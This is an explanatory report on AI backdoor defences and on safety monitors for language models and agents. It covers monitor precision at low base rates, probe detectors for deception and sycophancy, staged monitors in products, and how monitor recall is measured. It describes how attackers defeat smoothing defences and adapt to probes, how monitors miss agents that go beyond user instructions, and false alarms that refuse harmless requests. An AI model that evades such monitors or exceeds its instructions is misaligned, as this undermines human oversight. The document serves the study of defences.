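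A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed running the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise, and averaging the answers. This blocks triggers that depend on a small change to the input, if the correct answers also vary smoothly with the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change. Further training is not reliable either, because in the same paper they proved that a designer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

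Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, develop a more general approach. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The basic idea is to calculate the answer for a suspicious input from the model's outputs on random inputs, without running the model on the suspicious input itself.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000, meaning that it keeps only the last three digits, and that it gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who needs 123 + 456 picks a random number, say 700, and asks for three other results:

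123 + 700 = 823

456 − 700 = 756 (modulo 1,000)

823 + 756 = 579 (modulo 1,000)

The chance of an error in at least one of the three steps is at most 45%. The user can repeat the process with different random numbers and take the most common answer, which is almost certain to be correct. The user never submits the original sum, so it doesn't matter whether the program would have got it wrong.

This simple version assumes the errors are random. The last step always has the answer 579, so an attacker could defeat the method by corrupting every addition with that answer, which is only one addition in 1,000. To handle deliberate errors, the theorems use questions that each look like a random input when taken separately.

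One of the theorems applies when the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input and extrapolates from the model's outputs there to estimate the correct output at the suspicious input. Suppose the points are at distances 8 and 10 from the suspicious input and the model's outputs are 26 and 30. The output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the estimate at distance 0 is 10. Repeating this with other points and taking the median protects against a few corrupted outputs.

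Extending the line also magnifies small errors. If the two answers had been 26.1 and 29.9, the estimate would have been 10.9, with an error nine times as large as the error in either answer. In the theorem, the magnification grows in proportion to the number of input variables, although a refined version magnifies errors somewhat less when the noise in the correct answers is not malicious. Other theorems cover polynomials and certain functions of yes/no variables, including shallow decision trees. For the functions of yes/no variables, the defender obtains an entire clean model instead of one answer at a time.

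These methods require no access to the model's weights and no security assumptions about the model. The defender only has to check that it is accurate on average. However, the task's correct answers must have a known mathematical structure. The attacker may choose the suspicious input but not the task, whereas in the backdoor game the attacker chooses the function and the distribution but not the trigger. The approach is hard to use on language models mainly because nobody has identified a comparable structure in tasks such as writing code or answering questions, so there is no established way to replace a suspicious prompt with random ones and reconstruct the answer.

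Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, give another reason to defend a model while it is running. They study inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model that has no planted backdoor. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with the same budget. The task is artificial, so the proof shows that such an advantage is possible but not how large it would be for a real language model.

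## What a warning signal is worth at very low base rates

When dangerous cases are very rare, even a monitor that catches most of them can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and one in a million, or 10 a day, leads to harm. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch nine of these and also flag about 100,000 harmless requests. The signal is a strong precursor, since a flagged request is about 90 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, but only about one alarm in 11,000 is real.

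The share of alarms that are real is the monitor's precision. With base rate b, recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = (b × R) / [b × R + (1 − b) × F]

Suppose a monitor checks about 10 million responses a day and catches nine of the ten dangerous ones. For one alarm in ten to be real, it can raise at most 81 false alarms a day, which is a false positive rate of about 8 in a million. Better recall hardly helps, because catching all ten would add only one true alarm a day.

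If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing one day's alarms would take about 8,300 hours, or more than 900 hours for every harmful case caught. If the service instead refused the flagged requests, the monitor would be worthwhile only if preventing one harmful case justified about 11,000 needless refusals. That many refusals could be acceptable to prevent a catastrophe but far too many to prevent a rude answer.

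People also become less careful when nearly everything they check is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands, one of which per session had been replaced with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code, but one dangerous command in 50 is still far more frequent than one real alarm in 11,000.

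### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC depends on the whole ranking of cases, but a monitor for rare failures can use only the very top of it. Suppose 1% of harmless requests score above every harmful one and the other 99% score below. The AUROC is 0.99, yet any threshold with a false positive rate below 1% misses every harmful request. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests instead form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.99 gives 83% recall at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 15% at 8 in a million. Reaching 90% recall at that lower rate would take an AUROC of about 0.99996.

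*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports both measures for Llama-3.1-8B probes that detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The researchers tested each probe on new examples of the same kind as its training data and on different data. For example, they trained the high-stakes probe on single messages written by a language model and tested it on real multi-turn conversations.

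| Probe | Test data | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, learned token weights | similar | 0.996 | 94.4% |
| High stakes, learned token weights | different | 0.755 | 7.3% |
| Sycophancy, learned token weights | similar | 0.974 | 86.5% |
| Sycophancy, learned token weights | different | 0.861 | 5.0% |
| Sycophancy, last token only | similar | 0.976 | 86.2% |
| Sycophancy, last token only | different | 0.879 | 20.0% |
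| Deception, average over tokens | similar | 1.000 | not measurable |
| Deception, average over tokens | different | 0.706 | 7.8% |

The two sycophancy probes have almost the same AUROC on different data, but one catches four times as many cases as the other. With 7.3% recall, the monitor in the opening example would catch fewer than one harmful case a day and still raise 100,000 false alarms. The deception probe's perfect AUROC comes from a test with fewer than 100 honest examples, too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%.

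Bajwa and Poesio studied a small model, and they cite an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model that reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on the same high-stakes conversations. However, their recall figures are generous in one respect. They measured recall at exactly 1% false positives, which requires a new threshold for each test, but an operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors at fixed thresholds. One detector, which looked for hijacked agents using records of their tool calls, had an AUROC of 0.879. It would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, and about 250 if 0.1% did. When the researchers hid all the tool names to imitate tools the detector had never seen, its AUROC fell only to 0.787, but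 its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of this detector's alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were deliberately difficult. The detector also flagged 22% of sessions in which an attack had failed, compared with 12% of ordinary sessions, so it was partly detecting the model's exposure to an attack rather than its commitment to acting on it.

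Two monitors with nearly the same AUROC can differ widely in the share of their alarms that are real. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor, uses a language model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's goal. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With its own decision rule and a 2% attack rate, about 10% of the alarms would be real with Llama and 32% with Claude.

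Published tests rarely show how well a warning signal would work at very low base rates. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, is more realistic and assumes that 8% of cases are harmful. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. A monitor that just met this standard would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If only one case in a million were harmful, about one in 37,000 of its alarms would be real.

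### What a second stage buys

A second monitor can recheck whatever the first one flags. Suppose both monitors have 95% recall, with false positive rates of 1% for the first and 0.1% for the second. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the harmful cases. If 10 of 10 million requests are harmful, the pair produces about nine true alarms and 100 false ones. Because the second monitor examines only about 1% of the traffic, it can cost 100 times as much per request as the first and still only double the total cost.

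Independence here means that the second stage is no more likely to flag a harmless request that the first stage flagged than any other harmless request. If the first stage also flags every harmless request that the second would flag, 10,000 false alarms remain instead of 100. If the second stage wrongly confirms just 2% of the first stage's false alarms, 2,000 remain.

Errors often overlap because some requests are hard for any monitor. A security teacher who asks how an attack works may use the same words as an attacker, and the text may not show which of them is asking. Two monitors trained on the same examples may also learn the same mistakes. But overlap in missed cases raises recall. If both stages miss the same harmful cases, the pair catches 95% of harmful cases, compared with 90% if their misses were independent, because the second stage flags every harmful case that the first one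 flags.

### Staged monitors in use

Several laboratories now use low-compute monitors to decide which cases get a more compute-intensive check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as Claude writes its answer. If the score is high, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

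In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which did not affect users, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals. The system used about one-fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that checked everything. The probe saves computation by reusing activations that the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier about eight billion.

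They also checked whether the probe and the separate classifiers make the same errors. On attempts to defeat the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers did. This is good evidence that activations add a partly independent signal, but because it comes from attacks, it bears more on missed attacks than on false alarms in ordinary traffic. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

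Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which the probe decides the cases it scores very high or very low and sends the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. A combination that cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every case also did better than Flash alone. Older probe designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and even the improved probes did little against attackers who adapted to them.

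A probe alone would usually raise too many false alarms. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) detects 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' transcripts but also flags 5.44% of harmless transcripts.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor that can block an action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports these results for a fast first stage and for both stages together:

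| | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through some of the dangerous actions the first stage caught. Both stages use the same model and read the same text, except for the final instruction, so they probably share many errors. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user.

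A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would be far too high if each alarm ended a session. If errors were independent, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic can accept this rate because a blocked agent gets an explanation and usually finds another way to continue. The system escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

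OpenAI monitors its employees' coding agents after the fact, and people review the more serious alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest level. That is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to investigate properly.

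### When failures are common

The same kind of probe can be useful right away when the failures are ordinary. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to stop agents that were unlikely to finish their tasks. They tested three small models on a crafting game and an online shopping task, with a probe checking the activations after each of the first six rounds. They set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could continue to the end. This reduced the number of generated tokens by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and task.

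The monitor's false positive rate is about 10%. Suppose half of all runs fail and the monitor catches 60% of those failures. Out of 100 runs, it correctly stops 30 and wrongly stops five, so six of every seven alarms are correct. If only one run in a million failed, about one in 167,000 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, too few for it to be useful.

Checking a run repeatedly gives it more chances to trigger a false alarm. Ruan and colleagues point out that if two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass 98% if they stop the same successful runs and 96% if they stop different ones. They therefore chose the thresholds for all six rounds together, which saved more than the best single check for every combination of model and task.

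Coding agents show a similar trade-off. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a monitor meant to stop at most about 5% of successful runs saved 15% to 20% of all tokens. For one model it saved 20.4%, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on how long the run had lasted. *BAGEN* (2026) stops a run without a probe, when the model itself predicts that it cannot finish the task. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

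### Measuring a monitor without enough failures

An operator also has to find out how good a monitor is, and for rare failures this may be harder than building it. If the true rate of an event is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple upper limit on p, with 95% confidence:

p ≤ about 3/n

The rule makes false positive rates fairly easy to check. If an operator runs the monitor on 375,000 harmless requests and it raises no alarms, the operator can conclude that the monitor's false positive rate is below 8 in a million, as long as those requests resemble real traffic.

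Recall is much harder to measure because it requires failures. To estimate a recall of 90% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an operator needs

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1² ≈ 35 failures

At one failure per million runs, that means about 35 million runs. Showing only that recall is at least 90% takes 29 failures if the monitor catches every one. Ruan and colleagues use the same calculation for the share of successful runs that their checks let through. If there are no false alarms, showing that this share is at least 98% takes 149 successful runs, and 99% takes 299. Those runs must also be new, because a threshold will look too good on the data used to choose it.

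The operator must also find the failures that the monitor missed. OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, which is a useful check, but people are more likely to report obvious failures than subtle ones. The monitor raised no top-severity alerts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because it may have missed severe cases. For 30 million runs, the rule of 3/n would put the rate of such alerts below one in 10 million. If the monitor catches only half of the severe cases, the upper limit on their rate is twice as high, and if it never catches a certain kind, the lack of alerts sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

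Even large laboratories have few real examples of serious misbehavior. *GPT 5.5*, a review of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) by the blogger thezvi, reports that a classifier for it caught 20 of 21 severe cases. With so few cases, the classifier's true recall could be from about 76% to nearly 100%. It caught 69% of a wider set of 63 borderline cases.

### Substitutes for real failures

Researchers can create failures instead of waiting for them. Anthropic has tested its Claude Code monitor on several kinds, although the monitor changed between the first two tests and the last two:

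| Failures in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Dangerous commands planted in the study with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | not given | 7% |

The first two rows describe the same version of the monitor, which missed real failures at three times the rate of artificial ones. This gap doesn't directly measure how much artificial tests overstate a monitor's performance, because the kinds of failure differ. Artificial attacks are often openly malicious, while real agents usually go too far while trying to help. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The 17% is also uncertain, because 52 cases are compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%, and Anthropic had used the same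 cases to tune the first stage.

Steered models can supply many more failures. However, steering changes the activations, so a probe might detect the steering instead of the failure. A tester can reduce this problem by feeding the steered model's text to the original model and running the probe on the original model's activations. Even then, the test measures recall only on the kinds of failure that steering produces.
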